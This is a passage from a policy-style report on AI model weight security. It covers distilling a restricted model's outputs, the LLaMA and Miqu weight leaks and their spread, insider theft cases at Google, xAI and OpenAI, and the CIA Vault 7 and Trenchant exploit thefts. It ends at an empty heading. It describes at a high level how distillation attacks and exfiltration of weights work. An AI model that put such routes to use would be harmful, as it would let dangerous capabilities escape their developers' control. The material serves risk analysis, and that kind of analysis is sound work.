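Users who lose hosted access keep the answers they have already received, which for a model like Mythos could include working attack code. They can also distil those answers into a model of their own. According to rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy measurably improves on risky tasks such as hacking. Collecting that many in two weeks would take more than 700 transcripts a day. A handful of people building websites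 would probably not have come close, but a well-organised rival with the same key might have. The rival would still have had to pay to train the copy, which would have imitated some of the model's abilities.

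## LLaMA and Miqu, two models whose weights did leak

Anthropic could shut out the Discord group because the group never had the weights. Other models' weights had reached the public at least twice before. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, known as Miqu, leaked in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to get them past its security. We can therefore learn little from these leaks about how someone gets a file out of a guarded network, but a good deal about what happens afterwards.

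### How LLaMA got out

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta argued that too few researchers could study such models, so it offered the weights to academics and to researchers in government, civil society and industry. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would judge each application separately and license the models only for noncommercial research. Approved applicants could lawfully download and hold a complete copy of the weights.

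On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of the models on the forum 4chan. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta would not say whether the files were genuine, but The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that an engineer with access to the official version had compared the two and found that they matched. Meta did acknowledge that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

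The leaker was probably an approved applicant. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), found a working download link from Meta among the leaked files. He thought Meta had generated a separate link for each applicant and could look up who had received this one. Analytics India Magazine also reported that the leaker had left in an identifier meant for tracing leaks. Meta could therefore probably have identified the leaker, but it has not publicly named anyone, and no lawsuit or prosecution is publicly known. The leaker had at least broken the terms on which Meta shared the model.

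Lindner's argument about the number of people with access applies to LLaMA, though it did not apply to the weights of Mythos Preview. Every approved researcher had the whole file, so any one of them could leak the model by posting it.

### From a download to a laptop

At first the leaked files were of little use to most people. LLaMA was a "raw" model, trained to continue a text but not to hold a conversation. The Verge reported on 8 March that setting it up took technical skill, and Stella Biderman, who directed the AI research group EleutherAI, expected computing power to be the main constraint. Early users also thought its output was poor. Presser traced this to the default settings in Meta's code, one of which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and corrected them. Using the model well took some expertise, but only one person needed it, because he could publish the fix.

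Hardware stopped being a barrier to the smaller versions almost as quickly. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook by quantising the weights to four bits each, or half a byte. The formula for file size shows how much difference this makes:

| Parameters | At two bytes each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
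| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |

The real files were slightly larger, because the format also stores some numbers for scaling the weights. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, gives about 4 GB for the smallest version and just under 8 GB for the next. By 11 March, eight days after the leak, he had run both on his own laptop. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and Willison had not expected to be able to run a model of that class at home for a few more years. He estimated that GPT-3 itself would need several specialised chips costing at least $8,000 each.

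Other people got the smallest version working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, on 12 March and on a phone the day after. These were mostly stunts, since the Raspberry Pi took about ten seconds per token and would have needed three-quarters of an hour to write a 200-word answer. Biderman had been talking about the largest version, and she was right that most people could not run it.

Derived models appeared just as fast. On 6 March, Presser guessed that a clever research group might turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or so. About a week later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, which they had made by training the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) reported that by 18 March people had built "a ridiculous amount of stuff" around the model.

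Some of this would have happened without the leak. Stanford's researchers were the kind of applicants Meta was approving, and Gerganov could have written llama.cpp with a lawful copy. But the program would have had far fewer users, since most people who tried it had no permission to hold the weights.

### What Meta's takedown notices achieved

Meta started trying to contain the leak within days. When Presser publicised the download link he had found, the company disabled it within two hours. He then spent about 90 minutes putting up his own copy, and he assumed that thousands of people downloaded the model from it.

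On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove a copy a user had posted. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, announced the request in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both sides to discuss it in public. The copy soon went offline, and Hugging Face's chief executive warned users not to upload the weights.

Meta's largest takedown came two weeks later. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's project and alleged that most of the other users' copies of it were infringing too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Presser's project was a short script that fetched the weights from somewhere else, so removing it made the model harder to find but did not remove the weights themselves. By then, Willison had been running LLaMA on his laptop for more than a week.

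The torrent was harder to take down because it had no central server that Meta could ask someone to switch off. Analytics India Magazine found it still working several days after the leak.

The notices did affect people who wanted to obey the law. Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. Willison warned his readers that they might not be able to legally build a commercial product on the model. A company with customers and lawyers would take that warning seriously, but a hobbyist or a criminal could ignore it.

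Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought this left LLaMA in the worst possible position. He told CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but accessible to "every malicious actor that seeks it out". He was right about malicious actors, but within a week of the leak anyone with a decent laptop and some patience could also use the model.

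### The senators' letter and Llama 2

Some security researchers expected the leak to cause immediate harm. Jeffrey Ladish told people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were more sceptical, pointing out that experts had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time but that there seemed to be no documented cases.

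Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a letter dated 6 June and published by the U.S. Senate (2023). They put most of the blame on Meta, which they thought "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son begging for money, while ChatGPT refused. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, how it had tracked the copies, and whether it had considered offering hosted access instead. Meta does not appear to have published a reply.

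The letter contains little evidence of harm from the leak. The senators' examples of serious abuse, such as pornographic deepfakes and malware, came from Stable Diffusion, an openly published image generator, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered only as a hosted service. They cited only one use of LLaMA by the public, which was to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Finding so little evidence is mildly reassuring about LLaMA but less so about leaks in general, because LLaMA was weak by today's standards and a scammer running a private copy would have been hard to trace.

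VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. Meta had become more willing to share its models, though Biderman had feared that the leak would discourage companies from doing so.

### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Nobody knew whose it was, but users noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and one researcher wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Some suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company tended to release models without explanation.

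A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, he attributed the leak to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 so that the company could start work quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy's source.

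The customer held the weights lawfully, and its employee presumably had permission to use them at work. This makes Miqu the closest public case to an insider leak of weights, although the insider worked for a customer, not for Mistral. Publishing the file almost certainly broke the customer's agreement with Mistral, but the terms are not public, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". He clearly knew something about who was responsible, but he named neither the employee nor the customer and did not say whether the watermark had helped identify them. No punishment is publicly known.

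### Why Mistral left the model up

Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove Miqu. Instead, he commented on the post that the user "might consider attribution". Mistral never publicly explained its mild response, but there are several likely reasons.

The most important is probably that the model was old. Mistral had finished its main training months earlier, and Mensch said the company had made good progress since. Mistral had also published the weights of a comparable model, Mixtral, through its own torrent in December 2023, as Willison described. The Decoder reported that Miqu did as well as Mixtral or better in users' first tests, so the leak gave the public only a modest improvement on what it could already download for free. But Mistral did have something to lose, because Miqu beat Mistral Medium in some of these tests, and Mistral was selling access to that model while keeping its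 weights private.

A takedown would also have been futile, and it would have annoyed the users whose goodwill Mistral depended on. In a discussion called *Ethical issue(s)*, someone asked Hugging Face to remove the model out of respect for Mistral, and most of the replies were hostile. One user was already sharing the model by torrent, and another promised to upload it again if it disappeared. A participant also claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak. This claim has little support, since Meta was committed to sharing its models with researchers before the leak.

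### What users could do with a compressed copy

Miqu had about 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each but 35 GB at half a byte each. A well-equipped hobbyist could run the 35 GB version, so the compressed copy was easier for the public to use than Mistral's original would have been.

Users lost some quality in exchange. A weight stored in four bits can take only sixteen values, so the compression program rounds each weight to the nearest one. A weight of 0.337, for example, might be stored as 0.35.

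Within days, a user published an "unquantised" version of Miqu. The user could convert a rounded weight such as 0.35 back into a two-byte number, but could not recover the original 0.337. The larger file was still useful because the usual tools for further training are built for two-byte weights. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, predicted that people would soon train versions of Miqu that beat GPT-4. That was optimistic, but the leaked copy was good enough to use and build on, so a developer can't assume that a leak is harmless because the copy is compressed.

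### How far the two cases apply to a restricted model

LLaMA and Miqu were small by the standards of 2026. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters would be about fourteen times as large as Miqu. Enthusiasts could not get such a model running on a laptop in eight days, and far fewer people could run it on any hardware.

Meta and Mistral had also completed the first two steps of the chain themselves by choosing to send the weights to outsiders. Someone who wanted to leak Mythos 5 would first have to get the file out of Anthropic's systems, so LLaMA's leak within a week doesn't show that a restricted model would leak about as quickly.

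Neither model was under a government restriction. People who reposted LLaMA risked a copyright notice and perhaps a lawsuit, while Mistral didn't even send notices to those who reposted Miqu. If a leaked model could be used for serious cyberattacks, hosting companies and cloud providers would probably act faster, whatever the legal status of its weights, and many individuals would be more cautious. But people could still share the model by torrent, which has no central server to shut down.

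These cases may understate the problem in only one respect, the demand for leaked copies. Within five months of the LLaMA leak, anyone could lawfully download the model's successor, and Mistral also kept publishing open models, so people had little reason to keep using the leaked copies. A restricted model might go much longer without a lawful substitute, which would give people a stronger motive to seek out a leaked copy and keep sharing it.

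### Leaks since Miqu

No later leak of a closed developer's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed as of December 2026. In 2024, RAND counted one leaked frontier model, and arguably two, which would fit LLaMA and Miqu. The Claude Code exposure does not count because it included no weights, although RedState's *Anthropic Dropped Its Own ‘Secret Formula’ Online and Now It’s Everywhere* (2026) compared it to Coca-Cola publishing its recipe.

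Confirming that a leak is genuine depends partly on the developer. Mensch acknowledged Miqu, but Meta refused to discuss whether the LLaMA files were real. Outsiders could check those files only because some had official copies. If a model's weights had never left the company, the developer could decline to comment, and outsiders would have to compare the leaked model's answers with those of the hosted version.

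Even so, users would surely notice if a model as capable as Mythos 5 appeared on a forum. They recognised Miqu as unusually good within days, before they knew who had made it. The lack of any report of such a leak is strong evidence that nobody has published the weights of a leading closed model, though someone could have taken them without publishing them.

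## Employees accused of taking secrets from Google, xAI and OpenAI

The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu had received the weights from someone entitled to share them, whereas a developer's own employee has to take material from inside the company. Three American AI companies have each accused one of their engineers of stealing secrets or trying to. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's trade secrets, though the judge later threw out half of the verdict. xAI sued Xuechen Li in August 2025 over files he had allegedly copied before leaving for OpenAI. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recorder in a conference room. None of the three cases is publicly known to involve the weights of a frontier model.

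### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to help write the software that runs its AI data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the data centres. According to the indictment, as summarised in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he copied such documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

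The documents described Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. Someone who understood them would know a great deal about building a machine to train large models, but would not have a model.

Prosecutors initially counted more than 500 files, but by June 2026 they cited 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published after the verdict, referred to just over two thousand pages containing trade secrets. The 14,000 pages presumably include everything Ding transferred, secret or not.

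Ding allegedly wanted to get ahead in business. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reported that about three weeks after the first upload, a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. By the following May he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. Zhisuan stated in one document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

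"He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," one of Ding's lawyers told the jury about the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). A defence expert testified that the documents would not let anyone reproduce Google's technology and had minimal value to competitors, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The prosecution's experts argued that the documents were extremely valuable. The jury sided with the prosecution, but the defence had a point about the consequences, since no public evidence shows that either startup built anything from Google's designs.

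### The verdict and the partial acquittal

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on fourteen counts, one of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years per count, compared with 10 for theft of trade secrets, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

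On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Prosecutors could show that in the autumn of 2023 Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and hoped to work with state-controlled organisations. But the thefts they had described to the jury had ended that spring, and Chhabria would not infer Ding's intent in April from his actions in September. The government replied that Ding might have had the plan from the start, and that he had continued the same crime in December 2023 by downloading the files to his own computer. Chhabria answered that prosecutors had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

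The judge who acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage thought even the later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

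On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000.

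By October Ding was appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department was appealing against the acquittal. The State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had invested in it, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's progress in AI owed nothing to stolen trade secrets.

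### xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li

xAI filed a civil complaint against Li, a former engineer on its Grok models, in federal court in California on 28 August 2025. It alleged that he copied confidential files in late July, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI, and that he had recently sold about $7 million of his xAI shares. xAI said the files covered technology more advanced than ChatGPT's that could save a competitor years of work, though as the plaintiff it had an obvious reason to stress their value.

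xAI said that Li admitted taking files when he met its representatives in August. That is the company's account of the meeting, and no court had tested it when xAI filed the complaint.

In early September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A judge can grant such an order before hearing the full evidence, to prevent harm that money could not repair later, so the order was not a finding that Li had taken anything. Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached employees to get xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged too little about what OpenAI itself had done, but allowed xAI to amend it.

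A restraining order like this one is useful against the theft of know-how when one rival is likely to benefit, because a judge can keep the employee away from the relevant work there. It would achieve very little once a model's weights were on a public torrent.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 an OpenAI security team found a recording device in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Executives often used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on 9 October. The company dismissed him the same day.

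Prosecutors charged Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years and remains unproven. He first appeared in court on 13 October. The FBI's complaint gives no possible motive for recording and identifies no intended recipient, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The published allegations don't mention a foreign government, though his nationality has encouraged speculation about one.

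OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. It said this four days after the arrest, with the investigation still open, and it would naturally want to reassure people. But the alleged method fits OpenAI's statement. A recorder in an executive meeting room cannot capture a trillion model weights, but it can pick up plans and research methods, some of which, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted, a listener could learn from a single conversation.

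Security researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the case as evidence that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The complaint supports them, though the weak control in this case was on a room. Camera footage allegedly showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it, and the room had no camera inside. A company that restricted every file on its network could still be exposed in this way.

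He allegedly entered the room again on 5 October, five days after OpenAI found the device. OpenAI said it had restricted his access to its systems and parts of its offices before his dismissal, so Forlini calls this entry a continued breakdown in security. Forlini may be right, but OpenAI was by then coordinating with the FBI and had installed a camera, which filmed him checking the place where the device had been. Investigators may therefore have been willing to let him in.

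### How long the companies took to notice

| Company | Time before discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 19 months after the first upload, nearly 8 after the last | News of Ding's appearance at an investor conference |
| xAI | Between two and three weeks, by its own account | A review of security logs |
| OpenAI | A few days, by its own account | A sweep for listening devices |

Google's software for detecting this kind of transfer missed Ding's for almost a year. According to the indictment, the company noticed a separate upload in early December 2023 but accepted his assurance that he had deleted the material and had no plans to leave. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*).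 Google searched his past activity only after this, and found the hundreds of earlier files.

Ding's public search for investors therefore exposed him. If he had passed the documents to someone else and stayed in his job, Google might have taken much longer to find out.

The table doesn't show that companies have become quicker to notice thefts since 2023, because it has only three cases and the companies were looking for different things. OpenAI found a physical object in a room that it had reason to sweep, which is little evidence of how soon it would notice a copied document. The table also leaves out thefts that nobody has discovered, which have the longest delays, so the longest delay it lists, nineteen months, is not an upper limit.

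### From documents to weights

Ding's conviction shows that even a well-paid engineer at a leading AI company may steal from it, since a jury found beyond reasonable doubt that he did. It also shows that a company can trust an employee, monitor its network and still fail to notice for a year and a half that its secrets have been taken.

Ding's copying of these documents doesn't show that he could have taken a model. He needed the documents for his work, and they were small. Even at 100 kilobytes a page, a generous estimate, 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes, about one seven-hundredth of the terabyte that a trillion-parameter model can take up. He reportedly had access to confidential information about Google's models, but none of the seven categories of secrets in the verdict consisted of weights. Developers also put special controls on weights that they could not put on ordinary design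 documents without stopping work.

In another respect, a theft of weights seems worse than Ding's. No one has shown that Ding built a supercomputer from his files, whereas someone with stolen weights could use them as soon as the hardware was ready. A nineteen-month delay would then cover most of the time the model was worth having.

Ding wanted to build a business, and xAI alleges that Li took its files on his way to a competitor. People with those aims have good reason to keep what they take secret, because it loses its commercial value once everyone has it. Of the five steps from access to wide use, these cases mainly concern the second, in which material leaves the company. None is an example of the third step in its public form, where an employee posts a stolen file online for everyone. An employee who did that would more likely be acting from conviction or a grievance, and nothing in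 the public record of these three cases suggests either motive.

### Foreign staff and vetting

Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals, and some people in Washington regard foreign employees as the main insider risk at AI companies. The America First Policy Institute says foreign nationals make up more than half of the researchers at the top companies, and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all the researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. It calls them a substantial threat, chiefly because one of them could use an unreleased model to attack American infrastructure on Beijing's behalf.

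A foreign government can offer an employee money, status and a place to live beyond the reach of American courts. At Ding's trial, prosecutors presented evidence that China runs talent programmes to attract people with his skills. Courts have also convicted Chinese citizens of spying in other industries. Hao Zhang, for instance, received eighteen months for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*.

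The institute's numbers are weaker support than they look. "Perhaps as much as 50%" is a ceiling, so the true share of Chinese researchers could be far lower. Even a large share would show only how many people are under suspicion, not how likely any of them is to steal. Judging that would require comparing the rate of theft among foreign staff with the rate among Americans, and the institute gives neither.

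Prosecutions can't easily fill the gap, because they depend on where investigators look. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. An earlier crackdown on academics with ties to China is a reason to take his worry seriously. In its first trial, the judge acquitted the engineer Anming Hu after finding that he had not set out to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021).

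Americans steal secrets as well. Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, received 46 months in prison for transferring more than 3,600 files from an American company that developed missile-detection technology, the Justice Department announced. Supporters of stricter vetting could reasonably cite his ties to China, but a rule that applied only to foreign persons would not have covered him. Anthony Levandowski had no such ties in his case. He received 18 months for taking Google's self-driving secrets as he left for Uber, an American rival (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). President Trump pardoned him the following January.

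If foreign researchers were three times as likely to steal as Americans, at three in ten thousand against one in ten thousand, a company that barred all foreigners would turn away more than 3,000 honest people for every thief. These rates are invented to illustrate the size of the trade-off, and they are meant to be generous to the institute. If half of the company's researchers had been foreign and it replaced them all with Americans, it would halve its expected number of thefts. It probably could not replace them because, by the institute's own figure, more than half of the field's best-placed researchers would be unavailable. Rozenshtein made a similar objection to the June order's effect on Anthropic's foreign staff.

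Vetting individuals is easier to defend than excluding a nationality, but a check at hiring would have missed much in these cases. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. Alfozan joined OpenAI with degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley and five years' experience at Meta, a record few employers would have questioned. The useful warning in Ding's case was an undeclared second job, which appeared only after he joined Google. An employer can check for undeclared jobs among all staff who handle its most sensitive material, regardless of nationality.

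## Secret hacking tools taken by insiders at the CIA and Trenchant

Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. He had a grievance of a kind that doesn't appear in the public record of the Google, xAI and OpenAI cases. Peter Williams, an executive at the defence contractor Trenchant, sold his company's tools to a Russian broker. Both employers depended on secrecy more than any AI company does, because an exploit, code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a device, can become worthless once the program's maker learns of the flaw. Both men succeeded anyway, so even that level of secrecy does not reliably stop insiders.

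### Schulte and Vault 7

From 2012 to 2016 Schulte wrote software for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which hacks foreign governments and terrorist organisations, and for a time he helped to administer the system it used to build its tools. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he fell out with another developer, and managers moved him to a different branch in March 2016. The next month he restored the powers he had lost over a project. Managers noticed, warned him, and ordered that developers give up their administrator privileges. On 20 April he copied the centre's development archives anyway, and within about two weeks he had sent them to WikiLeaks. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge for the CIA's response to his security breaches.

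WikiLeaks began publishing the material as "Vault 7" on 7 March 2017. The leak contained nearly 9,000 documents and files, according to TechTarget, and revealed previously undisclosed flaws in Windows, iOS and Android. By October, WikiLeaks had released mainly user and training guides and only a limited amount of source code. The public learned a lot about how the CIA hacked its targets but received fewer working tools than the size of the theft suggests.

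Prosecutors said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, endangered its staff and damaged its ability to gather intelligence. A former deputy director called it a "digital Pearl Harbor" at the trial. Outsiders can't check most of this because the operations are secret. But in an internal report, where it had little reason to exaggerate, the CIA also described the theft as the largest data loss in its history.

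A jury convicted Schulte of the theft in July 2022, more than six years after he committed it. On 1 February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison. The sentence also covered possessing images of child sexual abuse, lying to the FBI and contempt of court, but Fortune (2024) reported that most of it was for the leak. RCFP, an American press-freedom group, called it the longest sentence so far for disclosing national defence information outside traditional spying.

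### The CIA's review of its own security

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which Senator Ron Wyden later published in redacted form, describes how this happened and calls everyday security at the centre "woefully lax". The centre did not monitor what users did on its development network. People shared administrators' passwords, old data stayed available indefinitely, and most of the sensitive tools were open to staff who did not need them.

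The centre had nevertheless complied with every rule that applied to it. The CIA had put better safeguards on its main office network but exempted specialised systems like this one, whose owners argued that they needed speed and flexibility. The CIA had known for years that those systems needed protection too, because other government agencies had suffered similar breaches. It had also failed to act on warning signs about risky staff, partly because its security, medical and personnel offices did not share what they knew.

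The CIA had good security controls but did not use them on the network that held its cyber weapons. Vault 7 is therefore poor evidence about what those controls can do, but better evidence about whether an organisation will use them. If a spy agency let a busy engineering team work around its rules, an AI company racing its competitors might easily do the same.

### Williams and the Russian broker

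The theft at Trenchant is harder to blame on weak security. The company, a subsidiary of L3Harris, builds exploits for the US government and select allies. It stored its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet, and had systems to detect theft. Williams, an Australian, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA, so he had spent years in jobs that required trust. At Trenchant he could see everything on the secure network, including records of other people's activity.

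In April 2022 he contacted Operation Zero, a Russian firm that buys exploits and resells them to customers including the Russian government. He agreed to sell the first tool for about $240,000, according to *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, in the security newsletter Zero Day. He sold seven more over the next three years, under contracts that promised him more than $4 million in all. He is known to have received about $1.3 million of that.

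His motive is disputed. Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression, anxiety and burnout, but accepted that these had not caused his crimes. His brother wrote of financial pressure. Prosecutors replied that Williams had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the same period. They attributed the thefts to a "desire for more money, a better lifestyle, bigger home and more jewels", as quoted in Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. He may well have been both ill and greedy, but it is hard to believe that he needed the money when he earned that much and spent more than $718,000 on holidays.

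Trenchant learned of the leak from the FBI, which told the company in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. The first sale had taken place two and a half years earlier. Trenchant had just promoted Williams to general manager, and it put him in charge of the person investigating the leak. The inquiry found that nobody had broken into the secure network, and Trenchant dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, who denies taking anything.

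Williams sold another tool in June 2025, knowing the FBI was investigating. A few days later, FBI agents asked him how an insider might have stolen the code, and he described what he had done without saying that he had done it. On 6 August they showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

A prosecutor said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that the tools could have given Russia access to "millions of digital devices". The defence answered that the tools were unclassified commercial products, and that Williams had picked the ones he thought least likely to do harm. The court heard Trenchant's and the intelligence agencies' evidence of harm behind closed doors, so the public can't tell which side was closer to the truth. But Williams admitted that he had harmed the U.S. and Australian intelligence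 communities.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to seven years and three months in prison. Zero Day reported that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, though prosecutors had asked for $35 million. They based their figure on what Williams had told the FBI he thought two of the eight tools were worth.

Schulte's sentence was more than five times as long as Williams's, and his other crimes explain only part of the difference. Prosecutors charged Schulte with disclosing national defence information, but they charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, as they did Linwei Ding at Google. A company's model weights are commercial property and not normally classified, so an employee who took them would probably face charges more like Williams's.

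### Why strict secrecy did not stop them

Both men had powers that ordinary staff did not. Schulte had been an administrator. Williams could read the logs that might have exposed him, and he then oversaw the search for the thief. Air gaps and passwords mainly keep out strangers. To stop a person like Williams, an organisation needs someone else to watch him, and Trenchant had no one doing this until the FBI arrived.

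Two cases can't show how often such thefts happen. Thousands of people have worked with secret tools without leaking them, and that doesn't make the news. Some thefts go undetected, and others are only alleged. In July 2026, for example, the maker of Graykey, a tool for unlocking phones, sued a former employee for allegedly leaking an exploit, according to *Hacker wipes Romania's entire land registry database* (Cimpanu, 2026). Strict secrecy probably prevents many leaks, but a developer or government that plans on preventing all of them is assuming it can do better than the CIA has.

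### Publication and private sale

The CIA learned of its loss when WikiLeaks announced it, ten and a half months after the theft. The task force wrote that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state that kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Trenchant's experience supports this, since it took nearly three times as long to learn that its code was missing, and learned only because the FBI noticed that a broker had it.

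A thief who publishes a stolen file reveals the theft to its owner. If the file contains exploits, software makers can also read about the flaws and repair them. Schulte's leak did immediate damage to the CIA, but it also gave Apple, Google and Microsoft the chance to protect their customers. Williams's buyer had a strong reason to keep those companies from learning about the flaws, because a repair could make the exploits it had paid for useless.

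But tools sold to one buyer may still spread to others. Williams found that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and he kept selling. MeriTalk quotes a US Treasury statement that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero on the day Williams was sentenced. The sanctions may make it harder for the firm to do business, but they can't retrieve the tools.

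Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes the spread of Coruna, a private kit of 23 iPhone exploits. In February 2025 Google found a surveillance company's customer using parts of it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not say how the kit had passed from one group to the next. Some researchers think it may have begun as an American tool, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

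Coruna also shows that a patch only partly solves the problem. The kit does not work on iPhones with the latest software. But the flaws it used in February 2025 included one that Apple had fixed thirteen months earlier, so the attackers must have expected to find many people who had not installed the update.

### What would be different about model weights

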